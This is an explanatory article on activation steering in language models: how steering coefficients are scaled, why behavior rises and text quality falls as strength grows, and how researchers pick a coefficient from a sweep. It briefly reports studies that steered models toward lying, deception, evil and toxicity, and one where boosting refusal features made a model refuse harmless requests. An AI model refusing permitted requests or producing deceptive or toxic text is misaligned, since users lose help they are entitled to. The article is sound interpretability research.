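# Choosing the strength of a steering vector and reporting the trade-off between behavior and quality

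## What is a steering coefficient, and in what units is it stated?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state. The vector represents a concept or behavior, such as flattery, refusal or a stormy tone. The steering coefficient is the single number by which the operator multiplies the vector before adding it. Papers also call it strength, factor, multiplier or alpha.

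Steering barely changes the text when the coefficient is small and produces gibberish when it is large, so whether steering appears to work depends on the coefficient used. Papers also state the coefficient in different units, so the same number can refer to very different steering strengths.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. At each token position, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers called the activation (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each of the model's layers, 28 in the Qwen model and 32 in the Llama model, computes a result from the current activations and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores set the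 probabilities of the next token.

Each layer adds to the total rather than replacing it, so a vector added at layer 15 is still there at layer 32. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) therefore splits the effect of steering into the added vector itself, which travels straight through to the output, and everything else that the addition changes on the way. The first part is simple to calculate, but because of the second, nobody can work out a good coefficient by calculation alone.

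An activation is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, which papers call the norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Most confusion about coefficients is about vector lengths.

### Building a vector and adding it

The usual way to make a steering vector is to take a difference of means. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, did this for an art installation that reworks Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm. An artist rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The team ran the 74 calmest and the 117 stormiest through a small Llama model and recorded the activation at the last token of each passage. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

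v = (mean activation on calm passages) − (mean activation on storm passages)

Features the two groups share, such as the English language and Conrad's style, largely cancel. The remaining vector points from storm towards calm, but it also includes any other difference that happened to separate the groups. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used variant, starts from matched pairs, such as one question with two opposed answers, and averages the differences within pairs, which gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's.

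Steering then consists of one operation at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the coefficient. The sign of α sets the direction, so with the vector above, a positive coefficient steers towards calm and a negative one towards storm. The length of the change to h is the size of α times the length of v, so readers need both numbers to judge how strong the steering is.

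To find a usable coefficient, researchers run a sweep, in which they generate text at a series of coefficients and score the output at each. Wei and colleagues gave every setting a behavior score and a quality score. The behavior score came from a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the artist's rating from the activations, and measured how stormy the passage was on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality score was a second language model's rating of the passage's coherence from 1 to 5. They needed both because a garbled passage could still get the highest storminess score.

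Suppose, as an invented example, that coefficients of −1, −2 and −4 give storm scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and coherence ratings of 4.5, 4 and 2. A researcher who chooses −2 has chosen an operating point, which consists of the coefficient (−2), the behavior score (0.6) and the quality rating (4). In practice it also includes the layer, because the same sweep at the next layer would give different scores.

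### Four units for one push

With a raw difference of means, as in the *Typhoon* installation, a coefficient of 1 shifts an activation by the full average gap between calm and storm. This gap is larger for some concepts than for others, so the same coefficient can produce shifts of different sizes. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) rescales the vectors for seven behaviors to their average length at each layer, then sweeps α from −2 to 2. This makes coefficients comparable across the seven behaviors within a layer but, as Raj points out, not between layers or models.

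Other researchers divide the steering vector by its own length, so that it has length 1. The coefficient is then the length of the vector they add to the model's activations. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) use this unit in *Playing Devil's Advocate* to steer against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and their coefficients run into the thousands.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods across hundreds of concepts, also starts from unit-length vectors for nearly all its methods, but it sets α to a steering factor multiplied by the concept's maximum activation. Here "activation" means a single number that measures how strongly the concept is present at one token. For a difference-of-means vector, it is the dot product of that vector with the token's activation vector. The maximum is the highest such value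 over a set of texts, so a factor of 1 pushes about as hard as the strongest natural occurrence of the concept in those texts.

The AxBench unit adapts to each concept, but it depends on which texts supplied the maximum. For vectors from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features), AxBench took the maximum from Neuronpedia, a public database of such features. Recomputing it from the paper's own evaluation data lowered the average overall score only from 0.165 to 0.152 on a scale of 0 to 2. However, AxBench chooses the factor separately for each concept, which would compensate for most of a change in scale. The scores may therefore stay similar even if the reported factors are no longer comparable.

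The remaining unit is a fraction of the activation's length. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) multiply a unit-length vector by α and by the length of the activation they are steering, and sweep α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raj sweeps the raw coefficient and also reports a relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the average activation length at that layer.

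How well the average works depends on how much lengths vary. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports measurements from 5,918 question–answer pairs. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation of the lengths at a layer was at most 8.5% of their mean in four main models and at most 14.6% across eight, which supports using the average. But the measurements cover only the last token of each text, so they don't show how much length varies between positions within a text. Scaling by each token's own length avoids this problem.

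Converting between the four units takes one division. Take an activation of length 100 and a push of length 40, with a raw vector of length 20 and a maximum activation of 50:

| Unit | Divide the push by | Coefficient | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the raw vector | the vector's length, 20 | 2 | Wei and colleagues |
| Multiplier on a unit-length vector | 1 | 40 | Kelkar and colleagues |
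| Factor on the maximum activation | the maximum, 50 | 0.8 | Wu and colleagues (AxBench) |
| Fraction of the activation's length | the activation's length, 100 | 0.4 | Xenos and colleagues |

The model receives the same push in every row.

Real lengths can differ by more than this. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a model that handles images and text, activations at the three steered layers had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. One unit of α would therefore have been about seven times larger in activation lengths than in vector lengths. The study rejected the larger unit on the grounds that it would push the model far outside anything in its training and produce degenerate text.

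### Why a bare coefficient does not travel

In their work on sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B at layer 22 of 46 and Qwen 3 32B at layer 32 of 64, using unit-length vectors in both. They swept coefficients of 500, 1000, 2000 and 5000 in each direction for Gemma, and 50, 100, 200 and 500 for Qwen. They attributed the tenfold difference to Qwen's shorter activations at that layer. A coefficient of 500 was therefore the weakest setting for Gemma but the strongest for Qwen, where it drove some runs into repetitive loops. A reader who applied Gemma's 500 to Qwen might conclude that steering destroys the model.

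Moving to another layer of the same model causes the same problem. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation length grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, because each layer adds to the running total. The rate differed even between models of one family. An added vector of fixed length may therefore be overwhelming near the input but negligible near the output.

Mismatched units can also produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with raw vectors and one fixed coefficient, and steering seemed to grow steadily more effective with model size. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length across models, with no clear relation to model size. A raw coefficient of 2 would therefore add a vector about a quarter as long as the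 activation in one model and more than half as long in another.

The trend depended on the units, a particular way of measuring the effect, and a fixed operating point, and correcting any one of the three removed it. With fractional units and an operating point chosen on separate concepts, the estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). This is compatible with both no trend and a moderate rise, so the audit undermines the original pattern but does not show that size makes no difference.

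Using the same fraction of activation length makes pushes equal in relative size, but a model may still respond differently to them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports an example in a 2-billion-parameter model, where the activation length scales the force of each coefficient. That length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so the same grid of coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder in absolute terms, and the text became incoherent at layer 24. If force there means coefficient times activation length, as the description implies, the push was the same fraction of the activation at both layers. Relative strength is the best common scale available, but a value that works at one layer is only a starting guess for the next.

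### Methods with a different kind of dial

Clamping, which Anthropic's researchers have used with sparse autoencoders, is one of the interventions whose strength setting is not a multiplier on an added vector. It sets a feature to a target value whatever its current value is. The update is h ← h + (αm − z)w, where w is the feature's direction, m its maximum activation, z its current value and α the chosen factor. With a maximum of 50 and a factor of 0.8, the target is 40. The update therefore adds 40w at a token where the feature's value is 0, and 25w at a token where it is already 15.

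Zero also means different things in the two methods. Adding a steering vector with a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unsteered, but clamping a feature to 0 removes it from the text. On AxBench, clamping did worse on average than addition for the same features (0.088 against 0.165), and Wu and colleagues noticed that small clamping factors affected the output in much the same way as large ones. A sweep over clamping factors is therefore a different experiment from a sweep over coefficients, even when the two grids look alike.

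Rotation methods use an angle instead of a multiplier. *Angular Steering* rotates the activation within a fixed plane without changing its length. When the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it is roughly equivalent to a rotation. For example, adding a vector of length 40 to an activation of length 100 turns the activation by about 22 degrees, though it also stretches it to about 108. In general, the angle depends on the activation's initial direction relative to the vector, so no single conversion holds. Other methods blend the original activation with an edited version and set the strength by the proportion of the blend. Xenos and colleagues treat angles and blending proportions as having no directly comparable setting in additive steering, and sweep each method over its own range.

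### What has to accompany the number

For someone else to reproduce a coefficient, a paper has to state at least the following:

- How the researchers scaled the vector: raw, unit-length, or rescaled to some average. If the coefficient is a factor on a maximum activation, the maximum and the texts it came from belong here as well.
- Which end of the vector is positive. The CAA vector of Kelkar and colleagues points towards sycophancy, so it reduces sycophancy at −2000 on Gemma, while their vector for a skeptical persona does so at +2000.
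- The layer, the total number of layers, and the place within the layer. A layer offers several points at which to add a vector, and papers differ on whether they count layers from 0 or from 1.
- The token positions. Kelkar and colleagues add the vector at every position, Wei and colleagues only at the newest token on each step of generation, and Raj from the point where the answer begins. The same α applied to a long prompt as well as the reply is a bigger intervention than α applied to the reply alone.

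Another laboratory can't reproduce a steering setup from "coefficient 2000" alone. It also needs the vector's length and where the vector was added, as in "+2000 on a unit-length vector, added to the residual stream at layer 22 of 46 at all token positions." With the average activation length at that layer, it can also work out a starting coefficient for a different model.

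## How do behavior and quality change as the coefficient grows?

In most published sweeps, the behavior score rises and the quality score falls as the coefficient increases from zero. At high coefficients the text becomes incoherent, and the behavior score may level off or drop. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (ICML 2026) derives much of this pattern mathematically from a simplified language model.

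### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model divides its vocabulary into equal groups of tokens, each of which is one concept. For example, lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters could be three concepts. The text the model has read so far (its context) contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has two probabilities, a higher one after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others, so "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

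The model stores one activation vector for each context and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to score every token, with no further layers. The theory also assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. The steering vector is the mean activation over contexts of the target concept minus the mean over an equal number of other contexts.

Because a single multiplication turns activations into scores, adding αv changes each token's score by α times a fixed number. The paper calls this number the token's log-odds, M(z):

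M(z) = (average of log p(z | context) over target contexts) − (average of log p(z | context) over the other contexts)

A token that is 7.4 times as likely after target contexts as after the others has an M of 2, since e² is about 7.4. Under the model's assumptions, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The steered probability of a token is then

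p(z) = p₀(z)·exp(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

where p₀(z) is its probability without steering. Raising α by 1 multiplies each token's weight by exp(M(z)), and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Tokens therefore compete for a fixed total, and a token can lose probability even while its own weight is growing.

### A worked example with three tokens

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, A, B and C. A and B belong to the target concept and have log-odds of 2 and 1, while C does not belong to it and has log-odds of −1. Without steering, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80.

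At α = 1, the weights are 0.05 × e² = 0.369, 0.15 × e = 0.408 and 0.80 × e⁻¹ = 0.294, which add up to 1.071. B's probability is 0.408 / 1.071, or 0.38. The same calculation at other coefficients gives:

| α | A (M = 2) | B (M = 1) | C (M = −1) | A and B together | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
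| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.87 |

B's probability more than doubles and then falls below its starting value, even though B belongs to the concept that the vector promotes. The last column shows why. A token's probability changes at the rate p(z) × (M(z) − average M), where the average weights each token's M by its current probability. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so the average rises. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average, which for B ends at α ≈ 1.16. A has the highest M, so the average never exceeds it and A's probability keeps rising. C has the lowest M, so its probability falls from the start.

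In the theory, the probability of every token except those with the highest or lowest M rises and then falls in this way. Off-target tokens have lower M than target tokens, so they peak earlier. If the example also had a very rare off-target token with an M of 0, its probability would peak at α ≈ 0.47, about 15% above its starting value.

This gives a range of coefficients in which the target concept has gained most of the probability but several different words still share it. In the example, going from α = 2 to α = 3 adds less than 0.03 to the concept's probability, but B loses more than half its share and A ends up with 87% of the total. The text is then likely to become repetitive. The position of each peak also depends on the context, so the best coefficient can differ from prompt to prompt.

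### The concept rises in an S-shape and the loss in a U-shape

Although B falls, the probability F of the target concept as a whole always rises with α. Its rate of change is F × (1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it). F × (1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1, so F rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. In the example, successive increases of 1 in α raise F by 0.53, 0.25 and 0.03.

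If a concept starts with a tiny probability, that probability barely changes at first as the coefficient grows. Sampled text may show no effect at this stage because the concept's tokens are still too unlikely to appear. A sweep that stops at small coefficients can therefore make a working vector look ineffective.

If all the tokens of a concept other than the target have the lowest M, the concept's probability falls steadily as the coefficient grows. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at both very large positive and very large negative coefficients. The paper's text describes this second case as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.

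As its measure of quality, the theory uses cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text. Lower is better. For small coefficients, the increase is approximately

½ × (variance of M) × α²

with the variance averaged over contexts. The curve is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point at α = 0. In the example the variance is 0.85, and the exact increase is 0.004 at α = 0.1 and 0.62 at α = 1. A tenfold increase in the coefficient makes the damage well over a hundred times larger.

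When α is close to zero, the benefit grows in proportion to α and the damage in proportion to α², so a usable range can exist even if every amount of steering does some harm. At α = 0.1, the target concept's probability has already risen by about 0.04.

Steering with a small coefficient in a helpful direction could lower a real model's loss on some kinds of text, because its predictions there can still improve. The claim that steering always does harm assumes perfect training, where the model's predictions already match the data and can only get worse.

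### Very large coefficients erase the prompt

In the simplified model, cross-entropy grows without limit as α increases. In a real transformer, it has a limit because the network normalizes the residual stream (rescales it to a standard size) before computing token scores. When α is very large, the steering vector makes up nearly all of the residual stream, and only its direction remains after rescaling.

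At high coefficients, the token scores approach a fixed set of values that depends on the steering vector and not on the prompt. The model then gives the same probabilities whether the prompt is a recipe or a legal question. Cross-entropy levels off because these probabilities stop changing as the coefficient grows, so a flat quality curve in this range means that the prompt no longer affects the output.

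### Where real models break the assumptions

A higher probability for words associated with a behavior such as sycophancy is only a rough proxy for the behavior itself. Real text mixes concepts, and the same word can be used to flatter in one sentence and criticize in another.

Real models also have layers after the point of steering. The added vector changes what these layers compute, so a token's score no longer changes in proportion to α. The formula for p(z) is therefore an approximation, and it is probably less accurate when more layers follow.

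The theory also differs from generation because it describes the choice of a single next token after a fixed context. During generation, each token the model picks joins the context for the next one. Once a steered model has written the same word three times, the repetition can make a fourth more likely. The theory has no term for this feedback, so it can't predict the coefficient at which a long answer will become incoherent.

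### Tests on eleven models

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* tests whether the curves hold despite these differences by steering eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. It uses twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying and mathematics. For each concept, it builds a difference-of-means vector from 500 texts that express the concept and 500 that do not.

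Token probabilities followed the predicted shapes. Of the eight tokens most likely at a coefficient of 200, most had risen, peaked and declined in probability, while a few kept rising. With vectors for evil, the likely tokens included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly". The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would become most likely. These matched the tokens with extreme log-odds when the team steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers. Steering early layers often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept.

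To measure concept probability, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and asked a second language model whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, as predicted, though the paper says only that the prediction was "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

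Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In some of these cases, punctuation marks had temporarily become the most likely tokens. In another, a small Gemma model steered towards evil, the early rise was false because the judge had counted weakly related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt with counterexamples removed most of that rise.

The original judge prompt also affects how to interpret the top of the curve, because it accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A steered model can therefore score close to 1 by repeating "murderous" indefinitely. These curves show that concept words become common, but not that the model produces usable text about the concept.

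The cross-entropy result held up best. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at large coefficients. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell as the team steered more strongly towards evil.

### What sweeps of generated text look like

AxBench provides the largest set of curves to compare. Wu and colleagues generated answers to ordinary instructions at 14 steering factors, for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept (the concept score) and how closely it related to the instruction (the instruct score).

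The average instruct score fell with every increase in the factor, for every steering method. The concept score rose and then fell in earlier layers, but in later layers it mostly kept rising across the whole range.

The later-layer curves are closer to the theory. This would be expected if the layers after the steering point cause the difference, because the simplified model has no such layers. With steering at an earlier layer, more of the network processes the distorted activation, and a very large coefficient may produce something other than the concept. AxBench did not test this explanation.

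Successful steering also directly causes some of the decline in the instruct score. If a user asks for a cookie recipe and the steered model works the Golden Gate Bridge into it, the answer is less relevant to the request even if every sentence is fluent. Increasing the concept's presence therefore reduces relevance even at small coefficients, while fluency may not decline until the coefficient is larger.

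Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the rise and fall in a more varied set of behaviors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 targets, including pirates, personality traits, deception, double spacing and Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. A language model scored trait expression, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell sharply towards zero across the whole range.

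A minority of targets, mainly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. This may be because a text can keep its formatting, such as double spaces, even after it stops making sense.

The paper orders the kinds of behavior differently in two places. In its description of the sweep, persona archetypes such as pirates reach higher peaks than personality traits, but its average steering scores are 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for persona archetypes. The common shape of the curves is therefore better supported than any ranking of which behaviors are easiest to steer.

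*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) swept the coefficient from −5 to 5 on a practical task, summarizing news articles, chat conversations and scientific papers. It steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, towards a topic, a sentiment, simpler language or toxicity. Unlike the other studies, it could compare the output with reference summaries and the source article.

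Topic scores rose up to a coefficient of 2 but were lower at 5, where the text had degraded. Sentiment scores rose throughout. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was steered for sentiment, similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. Toxicity hardly appeared below a coefficient of 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. At 2 the text was already deteriorating, so almost no coefficients for the toxicity vector gave both a clear effect and good text.

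Braun and colleagues also describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the target, such as a happy event that the article never mentions, and at higher coefficients it repeats words associated with the target. Fluency is not enough as the only quality score, because a summary can be fluent and still contain invented facts. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

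| Sweep | Behavior score as the coefficient grows | Quality as the coefficient grows |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, eleven models | mostly S-shaped | cross-entropy worsens, then levels off |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench), earlier layers | rises, then falls | instruct score falls throughout |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench), later layers | roughly keeps rising | instruct score falls throughout |
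| Bas and Novak, most behaviors | rises, then falls | coherence and relevance fall throughout |
| Braun and colleagues, sentiment in Llama 8B | rises throughout | similarity to references stable to about 1.5, then falls |

### More training examples move the best coefficient

The best coefficient also depends on how many examples went into the steering vector. Bas and Novak built vectors from different numbers of contrasting examples and swept coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients. With larger datasets, trait expression kept growing at higher coefficients, and quality collapsed only at larger coefficients than it did with small datasets.

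Sampling noise may explain why an operator can raise the coefficient further before the text breaks down when the vector comes from more examples. A vector from a few examples contains the real difference between the two groups plus accidental differences between those particular texts, and multiplying it by the coefficient α scales both. More examples average out the accidental part, so the same coefficient gives about the same push towards the behavior with less disturbance in irrelevant directions.

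However, part of the shift may come from the coefficient's units. Bas and Novak report that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. If they applied the vectors without rescaling, the same coefficient added a smaller vector with the larger datasets. Restating the coefficients as fractions of the activation's length would show how much of the shift remains. Bas and Novak also plot the result for only one persona, "Vegan", so the size of the shift for other behaviors is unknown.

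Anyone who recomputes a vector with more training data should therefore repeat the sweep. In the tests on eleven models, though, even vectors made from ten texts on each side steered the models and gave curves of the predicted shapes.

To reduce the need for sweeps, Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples goes with better steering. Across the 50 behaviors, they found essentially no correlation (r = −0.045). They conclude that practitioners can't use such simple statistics to choose a coefficient in advance. Their evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because they compared separation with average trait scores and not with the best coefficient for each behavior.

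### Early reports of a usable range

Researchers knew about the trade-off before they had a theory of it. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) was an early report of capability loss. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Stickland's team found that large coefficients could reduce a model's performance as much as halving its pretraining compute would.

Stickland's team tried to reduce the damage by retraining the model. They added steering vectors at random strengths during training and penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of the original, unsteered model. They acknowledge that this could, in principle, also train away the intended effect of steering. If such training works, the quality curve depends on the model as well as the vector, and retraining the model can widen the usable range of coefficients.

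Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) called the usable range the "sweet spot". It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, at factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply outside that range. A medical question-answering test gave similar results.

Steering had clear effects within the sweet spot, the range in which two knowledge tests stayed roughly stable. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from one end of this range to the other raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But other properties of the model could also change within the range. Steering with a feature labeled as gender-bias awareness increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, neither of which MMLU measures.

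The study also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which the researchers acknowledge made the curves noisy. This noise can hide a small decline near zero, where the theory predicts the least damage. The 29 features tested were on related subjects, so they provide little evidence about whether other concepts have the same range.

A few weeks later, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that strengthening features associated with refusal made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmless requests and score lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The researchers found no refusals among its answers to the test questions, so steering had damaged abilities unrelated to refusal.

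Later studies confirm that high coefficients damage quality but disagree about whether low ones do. Braun and colleagues found that similarity to reference summaries stayed flat at low coefficients, while AxBench found relevance declining from the start, as did Bas and Novak. The choice of quality score could account for much of this disagreement. A multiple-choice test requires only a single letter, and a model may still pick the right one after its longer answers have begun to drift off topic. A flat region on one quality score is therefore weak evidence that other kinds of output are unharmed.

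### Why a behavior curve needs a quality curve beside it

Behavior scores often fall at high coefficients because the text quality has collapsed, not because the vector has stopped working or reversed its effect. For example, if a summary steered towards football turns into repeated fragments, it is no longer about football, so its topic score drops even though the push towards football is stronger. If quality has collapsed, the operator should lower the coefficient. If quality is intact, the problem may be the vector, or the behavior score may be measuring the wrong thing.

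Collapsed text can also raise a behavior score. In the *Typhoon* installation, garbled passages scored as stormy. When Braun and colleagues steered strongly for toxicity, some models repeated toxic words in loops, which a toxicity classifier can score as highly toxic.

Some scores become meaningless as the coefficient grows. In the smallest Llama model, Braun and colleagues measured the difficulty of the summaries, with lower scores for simpler language. The average fell from 6.00 without steering to 4.94 at a coefficient of 1, then rose to 5.40 at 2, while the spread across summaries doubled. In a larger Llama model, the text was no longer readable once the coefficient exceeded 2, and different readability measures gave conflicting results about whether it was simple or complex.

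When the behavior score rises and then falls as the coefficient grows, a small and a large coefficient can give the same score. Suppose coefficients of 1 and 8 both give a behavior score of 0.5, and only their coherence ratings differ, at 4.6 and 1.3 out of 5. At 1, the model writes good text with a moderate amount of the behavior. At 8, it writes mostly gibberish, in which a judge can still recognize the behavior half the time.

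## How is one coefficient picked from a sweep?

To pick a coefficient, researchers decide which values to test, then apply a rule to select one based on the behavior and quality scores. Changing either the values or the rule can lead to very different reported results, even with the same steering vector.

### Setting the range

A sweep should include zero, because the unsteered scores show the model's quality before steering and whether it already shows the behavior. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They excluded every concept-prompt pair in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. Otherwise, very weak coefficients would have looked successful on those pairs even if they had no effect.

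The top of the range is harder to set, because a grid that suits one model may not suit another, and the right range also depends on how the vector was built. Fan and colleagues compared difference-of-means vectors with probe vectors, which use the direction a linear classifier learns when separating texts with the concept from texts without it. On two of the three models, the probe vectors needed coefficients about 20 times larger than the difference-of-means vectors did. On the third, the coefficient range for probe vectors was more than 20 times lower than on the other two.

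One solution is to base the candidate coefficients on a quantity measured in the model. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steers sparse-autoencoder features so that a model relies on a supplied document over its own memory. The paper searches over multiples of each feature's largest activation, the same unit as in AxBench.

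*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests raising the coefficient until the model clearly degenerates, then searching only below that point. The signs are that nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens, or that the output is the same whatever the prompt. Both are visible in the next-token probabilities, so this step doesn't require generating long answers or using a judge.

### Linear or logarithmic spacing

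Neighboring values differ by a fixed amount on a linear grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and by a fixed ratio on a logarithmic grid, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling from 1 reaches 128 in eight values, so a logarithmic grid suits a researcher who does not yet know the right order of magnitude. Its weakness is that it has no values between 64 and 128, which is about half the range.

A coarse grid of coefficients can skip over a narrow usable range, which makes the vector look useless. Fan and colleagues found that steering for some concepts went from too weak to incoherent within a small range of coefficients, while for others it changed gradually. A logarithmic sweep to find where the behavior starts to rise and the quality starts to fall, followed by a linear sweep inside that region, is safer. Fan and colleagues tested 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe vectors.

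### Prompts and answer length

The researcher averages scores over several prompts at each coefficient, and the average is noisy when there are few prompts. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is about 11 points for an average over 5 prompts and about 3.5 points for an average over 50. Using the same prompts at every coefficient makes the coefficients easier to compare, because a difficult prompt then tends to lower all the scores together. Wu and colleagues used 5 instructions to choose each AxBench factor, while Xenos and colleagues used 55 writing tasks for each emotion and 89 to 100 questions for each personality trait.

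The answers in the sweep should also be about as long as those in later use. For the *Typhoon* installation, Wei and colleagues selected settings that gave coherent text in a single continuation. They then had the model continue its own output for hundreds of steps. With fixed steering settings, a judge flagged 65% of the passages as degenerate, compared with 50% without steering.

A coefficient that works well for one paragraph may not work for a whole conversation. Xenos and colleagues tuned several methods on the first reply of a conversation and measured them over 20 turns. With CAA vectors, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck in repetition loops.

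### When the best value is at the edge

If the best coefficient is the largest one in the grid, the score may still have been rising when the sweep stopped. The sweep should then continue with larger coefficients until the score falls or, if there is a quality floor, until a coefficient fails to meet it.

Xenos and colleagues published the strengths they selected. On Qwen3 8B, they selected 1.0, the highest strength in the grid, for the CAA vectors of 9 of 50 AxBench concepts. This is a sensible upper limit because the added vector is then as long as the activation, but the sweep can't show whether 1.2 would have scored higher for those nine concepts.

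If the selected coefficient is the smallest in the grid, researchers should test smaller values, unless the selection came from a tie. When no coefficient produces the concept, a score such as the harmonic mean is zero everywhere, and a program that returns the first maximum will report the smallest coefficient. For the same CAA vectors, the selected coefficient was 0.1 for 11 concepts, and ties may explain some of these. Researchers should check the winning score as well as where it falls in the grid. If that score is 0, the paper should report that steering did not help under that rule.

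### Selection rules on one sweep

The following invented sweep, for a steering method called method A, shows how much the rule matters. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Coefficient | Behavior | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95 | 18.1 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 92 | 45.2 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 84 | 70.0 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 70 | 74.7 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 40 | 54.4 |

**Highest behavior score.** A researcher who looks only at behavior chooses 0.8. Compared with 0.6, this raises the behavior score by 5 points and lowers the quality score by 30. Because 0.8 is also the largest coefficient tested, a researcher following this rule would go on to try larger ones.

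**Highest combined score.** This rule picks the coefficient with the highest harmonic mean of behavior b and quality q, 2bq / (b + q). In this sweep, that coefficient is 0.6. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low, so good quality can't make up for missing behavior. An ordinary average also peaks at 0.6 here, but it gives the unsteered model 52.5. If a weaker vector raised behavior only to 40 and lowered quality to 60, its average would be 50, and the researcher would choose not to steer at all. Its harmonic mean would be 48, well above the unsteered model's 18.1.

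Every combined score sets how much loss of quality is acceptable for a given gain in behavior. If quality counts twice as much as behavior in an ordinary average, the best coefficient in the table moves from 0.6 to 0.4. Few users of steering would deliberately choose the trade-off that a harmonic mean sets.

The researcher can pick the coefficient with the **highest behavior score above a quality floor**. With a floor of 75, the eligible coefficients are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the researcher chooses 0.4. With a floor of 85, only 0 and 0.2 are eligible, and the researcher chooses 0.2. Setting a floor makes the acceptable damage explicit, but differences in quality above the floor don't affect the choice. With the floor at 75, the researcher would choose 0.4 over a coefficient with a quality of 99 and a behavior score of 59.

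**A finer sweep can follow the coarse one.** In the table, raising the quality floor from 84 to 85 halves the behavior score, from 60 to 30. Much of that drop occurs because the first sweep tested nothing between 0.2 and 0.4. If the scores change in a straight line between tested points, a second sweep in steps of 0.05 would find a coefficient of 0.35, with a quality of 86 and a behavior score of 52.5. The second sweep helps less when the coefficient is picked by harmonic mean, which on the same assumption is no higher at 0.55 or 0.65 than at 0.6.

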